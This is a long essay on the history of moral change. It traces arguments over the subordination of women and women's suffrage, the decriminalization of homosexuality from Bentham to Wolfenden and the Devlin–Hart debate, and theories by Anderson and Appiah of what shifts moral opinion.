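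Even someone who ranks humans far above animals may have to condemn factory farming. Suppose a chicken's suffering counts a hundredth as much as a person's. About 70 billion chickens a year, each living six weeks, add up to some 8 billion years of chicken life. If those lives are mostly miserable, that is as bad as 80 million people being miserable for a year. But this calculation assumes we can add up small harms across species, as a utilitarian would. Many people who dislike cruelty would reject that assumption, or would say that a chicken's suffering counts for far less than a hundredth.

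For this reason nobody can yet add factory farming to the historical record without taking a side. We can credit Singer with being right early only if we already accept something like his principle, and we can count him among the theorists who went wrong only if we trust the commonsense ranking of humans over animals, which the record is supposed to help us evaluate. Waiting might not settle the matter either. If meat grown from cells becomes cheaper than meat from animals, our descendants may well condemn factory farms, but their judgment might just reflect the fact that they no longer need them.

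## Who made the case against the subordination of women?

In most societies that have left written laws, men governed and women owed obedience to their fathers or husbands. In England in 1867, a wife's earnings belonged to her husband, and no woman could vote in parliamentary elections. Philosophers had argued about the subordination of women since ancient Athens, and several of the most systematic philosophers defended it.

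### Plato and Aristotle

In *The Republic*, Plato proposes that women should help rule and defend his ideal city. He considers the objection that people should do the work that suits their nature, and that men and women have different natures. He replies that a difference matters only if it affects the job. Bald men differ from men with hair, but nobody would forbid one group to mend shoes because the other does. Whether someone bears children or begets them does not affect governing, so women with the right talents should have the same training and duties as men.

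In the same passage Plato claims that men outdo women at everything, even weaving and cooking. Annas, in *Plato's Republic and Feminism*, points out that this leaves a gap in his argument. He shows that no job suits only women, because men would do it better, but his opponent wants to know whether some jobs suit only men. If men learn faster and remember more, a city that wants the best generals might reasonably train only men. Plato could answer that the city should still promote any woman who beats the male candidates, though very few women might then hold office. *Plato on Women's Natural Ability* defends him, arguing that he never blames women's faults on their nature and thinks education could change them.

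Plato cared about what women could do for the city. As Annas notes, he never asks whether they are unhappy at home, and he would presumably have forced an unwilling woman to serve. His proposal changed nothing in the ancient world, according to Liberty Fund's *In the Reading Room with Plato and Feminism* (2022).

Aristotle, Plato's student, rejected Plato's argument that women could share in ruling. Plato had compared his rulers to watchdogs, whose females hunt alongside the males, and Aristotle answered that dogs have no household to run. He held that a woman can deliberate but that her deliberation lacks authority, so her husband should rule her. Scholars disagree about whether he meant that women cannot control their feelings, which he would have needed evidence to show, or that nobody listens to them, in which case he was using the custom to justify itself.

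### Minds without a sex

Descartes's separation of mind from body harmed animals but helped women. In 1673 his follower François Poulain de la Barre published *On the Equality of the Two Sexes*. He argued that the mind has no sex, because the sexes differ only in their bodies and the mind is distinct from the body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *François Poulain de la Barre*, he also used Descartes's method of doubt to attack the belief that women are inferior. The method is to set aside any belief one has merely absorbed. In a passage quoted in A Bit of History's *The surprising 17th century origins of radical feminism* (2018), he attributed women's position to "the rule of the stronger". Few people read him. In the twentieth century a French psychologist found a copy of his work in the national library with its pages still uncut.

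Most people now accept Poulain's conclusion, but he based it on the view that minds are separate from bodies, which few philosophers still hold. If people think with their brains, then men's and women's brains might differ, and his argument no longer rules this out. The acceptance of his conclusion today is therefore poor evidence for his theory.

Mary Astell, an English writer who also admired Descartes, proposed a women's college in 1694. A few years later she asked why all women are born slaves if all men are born free. She did not think all men were born free; she wanted to embarrass Whigs who limited the king's power over them but not their own power over their wives. Astell was a Tory who thought subjects should obey their king and wives should obey the husbands they had chosen, and she wrote pamphlets against religious dissenters. She advised women to think very hard before marrying.

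### Rousseau and his critics

Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted citizens to make their own laws, but he included only men. In *Emile* (1762) he argued that in sex one partner must be active and strong and the other passive and weak, and inferred that women are made to please men. He also argued that a father will support children only if he believes they are his. He concluded that a wife must be faithful and be seen to be faithful, so girls should learn to submit to restraint and care what people think, while boys should learn to ignore other people's opinions. The argument about fathers is the better of the two, but it shows at most that wives should be faithful, which is no reason to keep them from studying geometry or voting.

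The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician, argued against the traditional subordination of women in a short essay in 1790. The French revolutionaries said that people have rights because they can feel, form moral ideas and reason about them. Condorcet replied that women can do all this too, so either nobody has rights or women have the same ones as men. When people objected that pregnancy made women unfit for politics, he answered that nobody would take the vote from men who get gout every winter. He did not need to show that women were as talented as men, because the revolutionaries did not require talent of male voters. Yet his draft constitution of 1793 gave the vote only to men, and later that year the revolutionary government closed women's political clubs.

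In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), Mary Wollstonecraft argued that God gave human beings reason so that they could become virtuous, and that obeying without understanding is not virtue. She concluded that if women have souls, they need an education that trains their reason. She thought anyone who had to live by pleasing a master would develop the vanity and cunning that Rousseau considered natural to women. She pointed to army officers, who also learned manners before morals and were just as fond of dancing and dress. Rousseau had warned that women would lose their power over men if they became like them. She replied, "I do not wish them to have power over men; but over themselves." She only hinted that women should have the vote, and she expected people to laugh at the idea.

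G. W. F. Hegel made a more elaborate argument on Rousseau's side. In his *Philosophy of Right* (1821), he held that a free society needs both the family, held together by love, and the state, held together by general laws. He assigned women to the family and men to the state, learning and work. He thought that women judged by inclination and opinion, and that the state was in danger when they governed. But in his account men belong to both the family and the state, and he never shows why women could not.

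### The utilitarians disagree

James Mill, Bentham's ally, argued that people need the vote because anyone with power over others will use it for his own benefit. He then excluded women, claiming that their fathers' and husbands' interests included theirs. William Thompson, an Irish landowner and socialist, answered in 1825 with a book that he credited largely to his friend Anna Wheeler. They pointed out that many women had neither father nor husband, and that if everyone abuses power, James Mill had to explain why husbands were an exception. Thompson and Wheeler, who were also utilitarians, doubted that legal equality would be enough while women had to both raise children and compete with men for wages. They wanted people to live in cooperative communities that shared the work.

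Karnofsky credits Bentham with favouring equal rights for women, which Bentham did in private. *The interests of women in Bentham's late constitutional thought* (De Champs 2022) describes a constitution that he drafted for France in 1789 but never published. It gave the vote to every adult citizen, "male or female", who was sane and could read, and it let women stand for office. Bentham answered the objection that women had domestic duties by saying that men had them too.

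When Bentham came out for parliamentary reform in 1817, he called votes for women "premature" and feared that the idea would bring scorn on the whole plan. His *Constitutional Code* of 1830 excluded women without giving a reason, although in an 1822 manuscript he had blamed their exclusion on "tyranny and prejudice". He did offer them some smaller roles. For example, in court cases where the interests of the sexes conflicted, two women would join three men on a panel that monitored the judge.

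The political theorist Terence Ball thinks Bentham also held back because he believed women were inferior. Bentham wrote that women commonly had weaker intellects, but he added that men had caused much of this weakness through the same power they used it to justify. The manuscripts better support a tactical explanation. Bentham anticipated women's suffrage by more than a century but did little to bring it about. His theory implied that women should vote, but it also gave him a reason to keep quiet, since a proposal that failed and caused other reforms to fail would make nobody happier.

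### John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor Mill

John Stuart Mill took the opposite side from his father, James Mill. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he began with the strongest evidence against his view, that nearly everyone rejected it. He was willing to lose the argument unless he could show that "my judge has been tampered with", meaning that custom and general opinion had causes other than being right. He accepted that a universal custom would count for something if people had adopted it after trying the alternatives, but he argued that no society had tried equality. In his account, men ruled at first because they were stronger, and the law later turned their strength into a right.

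This is a useful test for any common opinion. The common belief that people should keep their promises passes fairly well, since everyone has suffered from broken promises. The belief that wives should obey fails, because the people who had the most say in forming it were the ones who benefited.

Mill answered the claim that nature had fitted women for the home by denying that anybody knows what women's nature is, "as long as they have only been seen in their present relation" to men. He compared men to gardeners who keep half of a tree in a hothouse and the other half in the snow, and then believe it grew that way by itself. To discover which differences between the sexes are natural, we would have to subtract everything that upbringing and circumstances could explain, and nobody knew how to do that. Asking women would not settle it either, because a wife who depends on her husband has good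 reason to tell him what he wants to hear, and most men had studied only one woman closely.

Mill then argued that lawmakers do not need to know what women can do. Nobody passes a law that only strong men may be blacksmiths, because weak blacksmiths lose their customers. Likewise, banning women from a job is unnecessary if none of them can do it, and wastes talent if some can.

Mill argued that nobody knows women's nature, but an opponent could object that nobody then knows equality will suit them. Mill answered that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom must prove the case for it, and that the only way to find out what women can do is to let them try. Critics such as the judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought men's greater strength was itself a good reason for unequal laws. Mill was less radical about marriage than his principle suggests, since he expected most wives to choose running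 a household over earning a living.

His wife, Harriet Taylor Mill, disagreed with him about that. In "Enfranchisement of Women" (1851) she argued that a wife who contributes to the family income will not be treated as a servant. Mill wrote in his *Autobiography* that he had believed in equality before they met, but that it was "little more than an abstract principle" until she taught him how far women's position affected everything else. Her own writings are probably too few to make her a major philosopher, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Harriet Taylor Mill*. But the 1851 essay mattered in America, where readers thought her husband had written it. According to the Worcester Women's History Project's *Harriet Taylor, "Enfranchisement of Women"*, his supposed authorship made the women's movement intellectually respectable when most commentators scoffed at it.

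### Preachers and petitioners

Quaker women had been preaching since the 1650s. Margaret Fell defended them in 1666 with arguments from the Bible, noting that women were the first to announce the resurrection. Lucretia Mott, a Quaker minister from Philadelphia, travelled to London in 1840 for the World Anti-Slavery Convention, which refused to seat her because she was a woman. Eight years later she and Elizabeth Cady Stanton, whom she had met there, helped organize a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, which about 300 people attended. Its declaration rewrote the Declaration of Independence to say that all men and women are created equal. Suffrage was the only demand that did not pass unanimously, and Mott had worried that demanding it would make them look ridiculous.

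Like the Germantown Quakers, the women at Seneca Falls applied a principle their neighbours already professed. Other campaigners argued from differences between the sexes. Frances Willard, who led the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, said women needed the vote to protect their homes from drunken men. In the early 1890s her union had about 150,000 members, while the main American suffrage association had about 13,000. Temperance campaigners also led the movement in New Zealand, which in 1893 became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections.

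Willard's argument persuaded people who would never have read Condorcet, because they could accept it and still believe that a woman's place was in the home. But it also let her opponents argue that if women are naturally purer than men, politics might spoil them. The argument from equal rights didn't have this weakness, though not everyone who used it was consistent. After the Civil War, Stanton opposed giving black men the vote before white women had it, and wrote contemptuously of the black and immigrant men who would make laws for educated women.

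Many women campaigned against women's suffrage. In 1889 the novelist Mary Ward, who had helped to found a women's college at Oxford, published an appeal signed by 104 women. They wanted women to have good schools and a role in local government but thought Parliament should be left to the men who would have to fight its wars. The social reformer Beatrice Potter signed the appeal but later changed her mind.

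In 1895 Massachusetts let women vote in a non-binding referendum on whether they should have the vote in local elections. Only about 23,000 women took part, fewer than one in twenty of those entitled to, and nearly all of them voted yes. Opponents had asked women to stay at home, so we cannot tell how many of those who didn't vote were against the measure and how many did not care. Mill would have said that women learn not to want what they cannot have. He was probably right about many of them, but it is hard to say this of Ward, who had thought about the question and had a public career.

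### How men voted

In May 1867 Mill, then an MP, moved to replace "man" with "person" in a bill to widen the franchise. His amendment would have given the vote to single women and widows who met the property qualification. He lost by 196 votes to 73, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Rix (2025), in *'The only really important public service I performed'*, notes that he had presented a petition for women's suffrage with 1,521 signatures in 1866.

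Mill's opponents appealed openly to common sense. Edward Karslake told him to bring less political economy to such questions and "a little more common sense", and added that not one lady in Essex had asked him to support the amendment. Samuel Laing said that nine men in ten, and nine women in ten, were instinctively against it. He admitted that they might be unable to give a single argument, but said he would back their instinct against Mill's logic. Another MP said he had asked two young ladies how they would vote, and they had answered that they would vote for whoever gave them the best diamond earrings.

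The result is only rough evidence of public opinion, because most MPs did not vote and most adults had no say in electing them. In 1870 the Commons backed a women's suffrage bill by 124 votes to 91 at an early stage, then rejected it a week later after the government opposed it. Some British women gained the vote in 1918, and women gained it on the same terms as men in 1928.

Switzerland provides better evidence because, under its constitution, every adult male citizen could vote on the question. According to the Swiss Parliament's history of the campaign, men rejected women's suffrage in 1959 by 654,939 votes to 323,727, then accepted it in 1971 with 66% in favor. Some Swiss women, led by Gertrud Haldimann, campaigned against it in both years.

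Younger voters cannot account for all of this change. If men vote for about fifty years, roughly a quarter of the electorate was replaced between the two referendums. Even if every man who died had voted no and every new voter voted yes, support would have risen only from 33% to about 57%. Unless the men who turned out in 1971 were a very different group from those who turned out for the first referendum, many men must have changed their minds.

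Some of the Swiss men who voted on women's suffrage in 1971 had already seen women vote in their own cantons. Vaud, Geneva and Neuchâtel had introduced women's suffrage for their own elections after supporting it in 1959, and by 1971 support there had reached 84%, 91% and 82%, according to Le News' *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago* (2021). This fits Mill's view that people learn by trying. But men in those cantons were more favourable to women's suffrage to begin with, and support also reached 80% in Basel-Landschaft, which had voted no in 1959. The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept women out of cantonal votes until 1990, when the federal supreme court overruled them.

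### Interests and arguments

The economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt explain how men could come to favour women's legal rights without moral persuasion. In their model, a man gains from power over his own wife but loses when other men have the same power over his daughters. He also wants his grandchildren to be well educated, and mothers with more bargaining power spend more on their children's schooling. As industry made education more valuable, men's interests as fathers began to outweigh their interests as husbands.

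Mill told the Commons in 1867 that rich fathers used marriage settlements to keep their daughters' property out of the husbands' hands, while they left poor men's daughters to the common law. Parliament let wives keep their earnings in 1870 and all their property in 1882, decades before it gave them the vote.

The theory explains property law better than suffrage. Switzerland was one of the richest and best-educated countries in the world when its men voted against women's suffrage, and New Zealand had been far poorer when it gave women the vote in 1893. Switzerland was slower partly because its government needed the approval of a majority of male voters, whereas a parliament can grant the vote once its leaders are persuaded. The need for a referendum cannot fully explain the delay, because male voters in Colorado approved women's suffrage in a referendum in 1893.

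Arguments by themselves also achieved little for a long time. Condorcet's case was as good in 1790 as in 1971, but the men it was meant for ignored it. It had more effect once governments had committed themselves to its premise. In 1968 the Swiss government considered signing the European Convention on Human Rights while opting out of the part on women's political rights. Women's associations protested so strongly that the government called the referendum of 1971 instead.

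## Did liberal theory bring about the decriminalization of homosexuality?

English courts could hang a man for sodomy until 1861. Sverdlik reports that they hanged fifty men for it between 1805 and 1832, and the last two in 1835. In 1967 Parliament legalized private sex between men, but only in England and Wales. Bentham had worked out most of the case for legalization about 180 years earlier, in an essay that almost nobody read.

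### Bentham's secret essay

Bentham wrote in *Offences Against One's Self*, around 1785, that he had been "tormenting" himself for years to find a good reason for punishing sex between men as severely as European states did. He could find none on the principle of utility. He argued that both partners are willing, so the act causes them pleasure and not pain, and nobody else has anything to fear from it. If one of them is unwilling, he added, the act is a different offence, a kind of rape.

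Bentham also answered other writers' objections to sex between men. Montesquieu thought it made men weak. Bentham replied that he knew of no medical evidence for this, and that the ancient Greeks and Romans, who practised it widely, were reputed to be sturdier and braver than modern Europeans. Voltaire thought that humanity would die out if everybody did it. Bentham wrote that if lowering the birth rate deserved burning, then "monks ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire." But he didn't think the population was at risk, because men who slept with men usually slept with women too, and the size of a population depends on how much food it can produce. He estimated that less than a hundredth of men's sexual capacity was enough to produce all the children women could bear.

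Bentham took the objection that sex between men would rob women of husbands more seriously, because he thought lawmakers should give women's interests exactly as much weight as men's. But custom already forbade unmarried women to have sex, so the only women who could lose were those who would otherwise have married. He expected them to be few, since men also marry for children, family alliances and companionship. If a husband was unfaithful with men, Bentham counted this as a loss to his wife only if the husband would not otherwise have been unfaithful with women.

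Long-lasting gay couples show that part of this argument is wrong. Bentham inferred from ancient authors that men desire other males only while those males are young, and concluded that no such attachment could compete with a marriage. Much of his ancient evidence also concerns relationships between men and boys, and a modern law would protect the boys.

Bentham concluded that people punished sodomy because it disgusted them, and that they mistook their disgust for a moral reason. If lawmakers had been thinking about harm, they would have punished the most harmful acts first, but England put men to death for sodomy while punishing maiming with only a fine and simple imprisonment. Bentham illustrated how antipathy works with James I, who hated both Anabaptists and tobacco. James burned an Anabaptist and, because he could not burn smokers, wrote a book against them. Bentham argued that a Protestant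 who thinks disgust justifies burning sodomites cannot consistently condemn the Portuguese for burning Jews.

A utilitarian has a problem here, because disgust is unpleasant and he has to count all unpleasant feelings. Suppose 10,000 men would each lose 100 units of happiness a year by giving up sex with men, and ten million other people each lose one unit a year from knowing that it goes on. Banning it would lose one million units and save ten million. Bentham saw the difficulty and replied that the disgust rested on prejudice, which argument could reduce, and that public contempt already punished these men more than enough. These are good reasons to try persuasion before prison, but they don't show that the sum will always favour the minority. Sverdlik also points out that if the contempt has no basis, a utilitarian ought to argue against it in public, which Bentham was not prepared to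 do.

Bentham was afraid to publish his defence of homosexuality. *Az ismeretlen Jeremy Bentham* (Horváth 2008) reports that he dreaded being suspected of the tastes he defended, and compared looking into the subject to putting a noose around one's own neck. He did talk about it with friends, including Aaron Burr, the former American vice-president. Between 1814 and 1818 he wrote about it again at much greater length, as part of an attack on Christian morality. *Gloomy terrors or the most intense pleasure?* (Schofield 2014) describes how Bentham read the story of Sodom as a condemnation of gang rape, and argued that Jesus never condemned homosexuality and had male lovers himself. In these manuscripts Bentham also defended unmarried mothers who killed their newborn babies, which few of his modern admirers mention.

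Writers disagree about when Bentham's work on homosexuality first appeared in print because there are two sets of manuscripts. Horváth explains that the editor C. K. Ogden printed some of the later material in 1930–31, under the title "Offences against Taste", and that Louis Crompton published the 1785 essay in 1978. A scholarly edition of the later writings followed in 2014. The Conversation's *200 year old text sheds light on Uganda's homophobic bill* quotes a note that someone added to the manuscript folder in the 1930s: "Would be prosecuted if published today." Parliament changed the law eleven years before the 1785 essay was published. The essay anticipated the reform by almost two centuries but did nothing to bring it about.

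### How France dropped the crime

France stopped treating sodomy as a crime in 1791, without public argument. Le Peletier de Saint-Fargeau, in *Rapport par M. le Pelletier de Saint-Fargeau sur le projet de Code*, told the National Assembly that its new penal code would remove many "imaginary crimes". He named heresy, sorcery and magic but not sodomy. He may have meant to include it among the offences he said superstition had created, or he may have thought it too shameful to mention. Condorcet had written that sodomy without violence violates nobody's rights, but there is no sign that the legislators were following him.

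Most people in France were no more tolerant after decriminalization. In 1794 Paris judges tried two men for the "crime against nature" and found to their surprise that it was no longer in the code, so they used the law against public indecency. The police watched and arrested gay men throughout the nineteenth century. Several officials asked for the old law to be restored, but legislators never restored it, probably because they had built the code on the principle that a crime must have a victim. In 1942 the Vichy government set the age of consent for gay sex at 21, and France kept a higher age of consent for gay sex than for straight sex until 1982.

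Liberal theory contributed to decriminalization, though indirectly. Enlightenment writers had persuaded French legislators that the law should punish injuries and not sins, so the legislators removed sodomy from the criminal law, along with witchcraft. Sodomy also ceased to be a crime in the Netherlands when Napoleon's armies imposed French law there in 1811. Ordinary moral opinion had very little to do with the change in either country.

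### From Mill to Wolfenden

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued for the harm principle, which holds that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. People may argue with a man whose life they think immoral, or avoid his company, but they may not coerce him for his own good. Mill had an answer to Bentham's problem about disgust. He wrote that other people's offence at a man's opinion is no more on a par with the man's own attachment to it than a thief's desire for a purse is with the owner's desire to keep it. This protects the minority, but only by refusing to count some pains at all, which is awkward for a utilitarian. Mill's defence was that people are happier in the long run in a society that leaves them alone. He did not mention homosexuality in the book.

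Almost a century later the British government asked a committee under John Wolfenden, a university vice-chancellor, to look at the laws on homosexuality and prostitution. In 1957 the committee recommended that sex in private between consenting men over 21 should no longer be a crime. The Human Dignity Trust's *Wolfenden Report* quotes the committee's view that it is not the law's function "to enforce any particular pattern of behaviour."

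History & Policy traces this reasoning to Bentham, who had classed homosexuality as an "imaginary offence", and to Mill. The reasoning is similar, but the committee wanted less change than Mill did. Mill worried about the pressure of public opinion as much as about the police, whereas most of the committee shared the public's distaste for homosexuality and saw no need to change it. The committee also proposed heavier penalties for offences in public. Some Anglican clergy had also concluded that some sins are none of the state's business, but from their own theology rather than from liberal theory.

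### Devlin's defence of common sense

Patrick Devlin, a senior judge, attacked the committee's principle in a lecture in 1959. He had planned to apply it to the rest of the criminal law, but changed his mind when he saw how much of the law it could not explain. A man who kills someone at the victim's request is still guilty of murder. Bigamy and incest between adults are crimes even when everyone involved consents. Devlin inferred that the criminal law had always enforced morality as well as preventing harm.

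He thought it was right to do so, because a society is partly a set of shared ideas about how to live, and will fall apart without them. The state may punish treason to preserve itself, and he thought it may punish immorality for the same reason. He accepted that what two men do in a bedroom threatens nobody. But he argued that the same is true of one man who gets drunk at home every night, and a country where half the population did so would be in trouble.

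Devlin would have discovered the shared morality by asking the kind of people who sit on juries, who need not be able to give reasons for their views. If ordinary people, thinking calmly, felt real disgust at a practice, he took this as a sign that it was close to the limit of what their society could bear. Mere dislike was not enough. He also wanted the law to tolerate as much freedom as it safely could, to respect privacy and to change slowly.

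Devlin defended the enforcement of commonsense morality more directly than any other writer in this dispute, and his case is better than its reputation. He argued that legislators have no neutral position from which to legislate, and that a country that trusts twelve ordinary people to decide whether a man hangs can hardly call their moral judgment worthless. He did not claim that the majority is always right about morals.

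H. L. A. Hart, the professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, replied in a broadcast that year and in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He argued that many of Devlin's examples have other explanations. The state may refuse to let people consent to their own deaths because it is protecting them from a bad decision, not punishing them for being wicked. Mill would have objected to this too, but Hart thought Mill had overestimated how well people know their own interests.

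Hart then asked what Devlin meant by saying that society would disintegrate. If Devlin was predicting that people would stop cooperating or obeying the law, he needed evidence, and Hart thought he had no more than the emperor Justinian had for believing that homosexuality caused earthquakes. If Devlin meant that a society with a different morality is a different society, the claim was true by definition, and by that definition English society had already ended several times without much harm to anyone. Hart agreed that no society can survive without rules against violence, theft and fraud, but he denied that someone who breaks the sexual rules is likely to break those too.

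Hart was also unwilling to treat disgust as evidence. People once felt the same horror of witches, and a legislator should find out whether a feeling rests on ignorance before he sends anyone to prison because of it. Hart also didn't think a ban could be justified by the distress people feel just from knowing what others do in private, since we would then be free to do only what nobody seriously objected to. He rejected the calculation that had troubled Bentham, which counted this distress, because he thought that anyone who values liberty at all has to leave it out.

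### Did society disintegrate?

Devlin's prediction is fairly easy to test. Denmark legalized sex between men in 1933 and Sweden in 1944, and people in both countries are among the most likely in the world to say in international surveys that they trust strangers. Recorded crime and divorce did rise in England for some time after 1967. But crime also rose in American states that kept their sodomy laws, and it has fallen in both England and the United States since the mid-1990s, while acceptance of gay people has grown greatly.

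Devlin could answer that England still has a shared morality, only a new one, and that it enforces this one too. In 2007 the government banned refusing goods and services to gay people, despite protests from religious conservatives. I think this answer is partly right, though turning a couple away from a hotel harms them, whereas their sharing a bed at home harms nobody. The answer also weakens Devlin's argument more than Hart's. If most people can reverse their view of a practice within two generations and go on living together peacefully, their initial disgust was no guide to what their society could survive. Devlin himself seems to have accepted that this particular law could go, since he signed a letter to *The Times* in 1965 supporting the reform.

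### What moved Parliament

Mill's ideas did not lead the government to set up the Wolfenden committee. Police in the early 1950s recorded several times as many homosexual offences as before the war. In 1954 a court jailed Lord Montagu, his cousin Michael Pitt-Rivers and the journalist Peter Wildeblood, mainly on the testimony of two airmen whom the prosecution had promised immunity. The case embarrassed many people who had no sympathy for homosexuality. The government appointed the committee that August. History & Policy describes it as a compromise between conservatives who wanted more control and liberals who wanted something more modern than prison.

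Blackmail was another problem with the law. Bentham had warned that the law made extortion easy, because two people who have been alone together can't prove that nothing happened. The 1961 film *Victim*, in which Dirk Bogarde plays a barrister who takes on a gang of blackmailers, brought the problem to a much larger audience than any philosopher had.

The committee heard from Alfred Kinsey, the American researcher whose surveys suggested that sex between men was far more common than people thought. It also heard from openly gay men, including Wildeblood. Some doctors said homosexuality was an illness, a view that much of the public accepted but the committee did not. The Church of England's Moral Welfare Council had called for reform in 1954, and Michael Ramsey, the archbishop of Canterbury, supported it in the House of Lords, though he still regarded the acts as sinful. From 1958 the Homosexual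 Law Reform Society lobbied MPs. Lord Arran, who introduced the bill in the Lords, had lost a brother, reportedly gay, to suicide.

In 1960 the Commons voted 213 to 99 against acting on the report. The bill passed seven years later because the election of 1966 had brought in more sympathetic MPs and the home secretary, Roy Jenkins, found parliamentary time for it.

Public opinion had changed in the meantime. In 1957 Gallup found that 38% of British adults agreed with the committee's proposal and 47% disagreed. In a 1965 poll for the *Daily Mail*, 63% said that homosexual acts in private should not be a crime, although 93% thought homosexuals needed medical or psychiatric treatment. On this evidence, the committee proposed decriminalization before most of the public supported it, and Parliament acted in 1967, after most already did. The polls asked different questions, so the shift may have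 been smaller than it looks.

Parliament was still well ahead of public opinion on homosexuality itself. As late as 1987, 64% of respondents to the British Social Attitudes survey said that sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong. Many of them must have thought so without wanting anyone imprisoned for it. Mill and Hart had argued for this separation of law from morals, and it is the best evidence that liberal ideas mattered. But people could also reach this position because they pitied those they believed to be ill, or because they thought sin should be left to God, and these reasons were probably more common than the harm principle.

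My guess is that scandal and blackmail made ministers want a way out of the problem, and that liberal theory gave them a respectable reason to change the law. Without Wolfenden's formula, MPs who disliked homosexuality would have found it harder to vote for the bill. The formula also limited the reform. The Act applied only to men over 21 in private, left out the armed forces, and increased some penalties for what men did in public. Prosecutions rose in the years after it passed. Scotland had to wait until 1980 and Northern Ireland until 1982, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the British government.

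American lawyers used similar reasoning. The American Law Institute left private consensual sodomy out of the model penal code it drafted in the 1950s, and in 1961 Illinois became the first state to decriminalize it. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law, and Chief Justice Burger wrote that striking it down would "cast aside millennia of moral teaching." The court reversed itself in 2003, in an opinion that cited the Wolfenden Report.

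### From toleration to approval

The men who passed the 1967 Act asked the public to tolerate homosexuality. The gay liberation movement, which reached Britain in 1970, asked for more, and urged gay people to come out. Coming out probably did a great deal to change minds. In Pew Research Center surveys, 61% of Americans in 1993 and 87% in 2013 said they knew someone gay or lesbian, and those who did were more likely to support gay rights. Some of the correlation must run the other way, because people prefer to come out to friends who will take it well. But coming out can also surprise someone who thought he had never met a gay person, and it is hard to go on believing that homosexuals are a threat to society when a friend or relative is gay.

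The share of British respondents who saw nothing wrong with gay sex rose from 17% in 1983 to 67% in 2022. American opinion has moved less steadily. When Gallup first asked in 1977 whether gay relations between consenting adults should be legal, Americans split evenly, 43% to 43%. Support fell to about a third in the mid-1980s, when AIDS was spreading, then rose to 79% in 2021. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, then slipped to 68% in 2025. The share of Americans who call gay relations morally acceptable fell further, from 71% to 64%, with most of the decline among Republicans.

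Sex between men is still a crime in more than sixty countries, many of which inherited the law from Britain. In March 2025, Trinidad and Tobago's Court of Appeal restored a ban that a judge had struck down in 2018. It ruled that the constitution protects old colonial laws and that only parliament can repeal them. In July 2025, a court in Saint Lucia struck down that island's ban. Burkina Faso and Mali, both former French colonies, inherited no such law. Mali introduced one in late 2024, and in September 2025 Burkina Faso's unelected parliament voted unanimously for a ban with prison terms of two to five years.

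## What changes a society's moral opinion: argument, feeling or political struggle?

Americans have largely changed their minds about homosexuality within one lifetime, whereas most societies accepted slavery for thousands of years. Philosophers who try to explain such differences disagree about whether people can correct their moral views by thinking about them or have to be made to change them by others.

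### Power and disruption

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people with unaccountable power over others tend to confuse what they want with what is right. Careful reasoning does not protect them, because they use it to find better excuses. Her example in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) is Condorcet, who thought slavery violated human rights but wanted to phase it out over decades. Tam explains in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that Condorcet imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge. He thought their masters should first teach them to use freedom responsibly, although he knew how brutal those masters were.

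Anderson points out that Condorcet showed no such patience about women, whose rights he wanted recognized immediately. This slightly overstates the contrast, since his own draft constitution left women out. Cugoano, who had been enslaved, is better evidence for her argument because he proposed a much faster plan than Condorcet's.

Anderson thinks moral inquiry needs safeguards against wishful thinking, just as medical research uses trials in which neither doctor nor patient knows who got the drug. She thinks the best safeguard is resistance by the people who suffer under a rule. She holds that right principles are those everyone could accept, so when masses of people refuse to go along with a rule, their refusal is evidence against it as well as pressure to change it. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than northern wage workers, but slaves kept escaping to the North,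 and no stream of free workers went south to become slaves.

She also wants societies to test moral principles by living under them. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) treats what happened in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery as such a test. According to Tam, white observers saw production fall and freed people refuse to work long hours, and concluded that they were unfit for freedom. The freed people were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. They wanted to be their own bosses, which the same observers admired in white farmers. A planter and a former slave could disagree about whether the same harvest showed that the experiment had worked, so Anderson thinks everyone affected must help to interpret the result. She finds that freed people won more freedom by contesting the terms of their labour than many white abolitionists'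 arguments would have given them.

If Anderson is right, opinion should change where oppressed people can disrupt ordinary life, and seldom anywhere else. Animal protection fits this prediction poorly, since animals cannot petition or strike, yet Parliament protected cattle in 1822. The abolition of judicial torture also fits poorly, because Frederick II gave up the practice without any movement of suspects. Anderson draws mainly on slavery, its aftermath and the American civil rights movement, where the victims could fight back. She could reply that protection for those who cannot fight back tends to be weak, and factory farming supports that claim.

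Tam doubts that the theory fits even British abolition. Enslaved people took little direct part in the campaign of 1787 to 1807, and black abolitionists in Britain were a small minority. Tam also agrees with Kwame Anthony Appiah that most Britons already knew slavery was wrong, and concludes that they had no moral error to correct. They tolerated the trade because they shared an idea of what Britain stood for, and campaigners had to change that idea. Some of Tam's evidence is weak. Tam notes that racist arguments carried little authority in Parliament in the early nineteenth century, but the campaign had been running for years by then and may have been why they carried so little.

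### Honour and sad stories

Appiah similarly argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that people often abandon a practice long after they have heard the arguments against it. Churches had condemned duelling for centuries, and English law treated killing a man in a duel as murder. Gentlemen fought anyway, including the Duke of Wellington in 1829, when he was prime minister. Appiah thinks they stopped when duels began to look ridiculous, partly because tradesmen had taken them up.

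Chinese critics had long called footbinding cruel, and the Manchu emperors had tried to ban it in the seventeenth century. In the 1890s reformers such as Kang Youwei complained that it made foreigners laugh at China. Families joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. When the sociologist Sidney Gamble surveyed a rural county south of Beijing in 1929, nearly every woman over forty had bound feet, but no girl under ten did.

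Honour mattered even with the pledges. A pledge removed the risk that a daughter with unbound feet would be left unmarried, but nobody needed one until some families wanted to stop binding, and embarrassment helps to explain why they wanted to. Honour can also work against reform. In several African countries, supporters of laws against gay sex defend them as resistance to Western pressure, so foreign criticism can make a government prouder of a ban.

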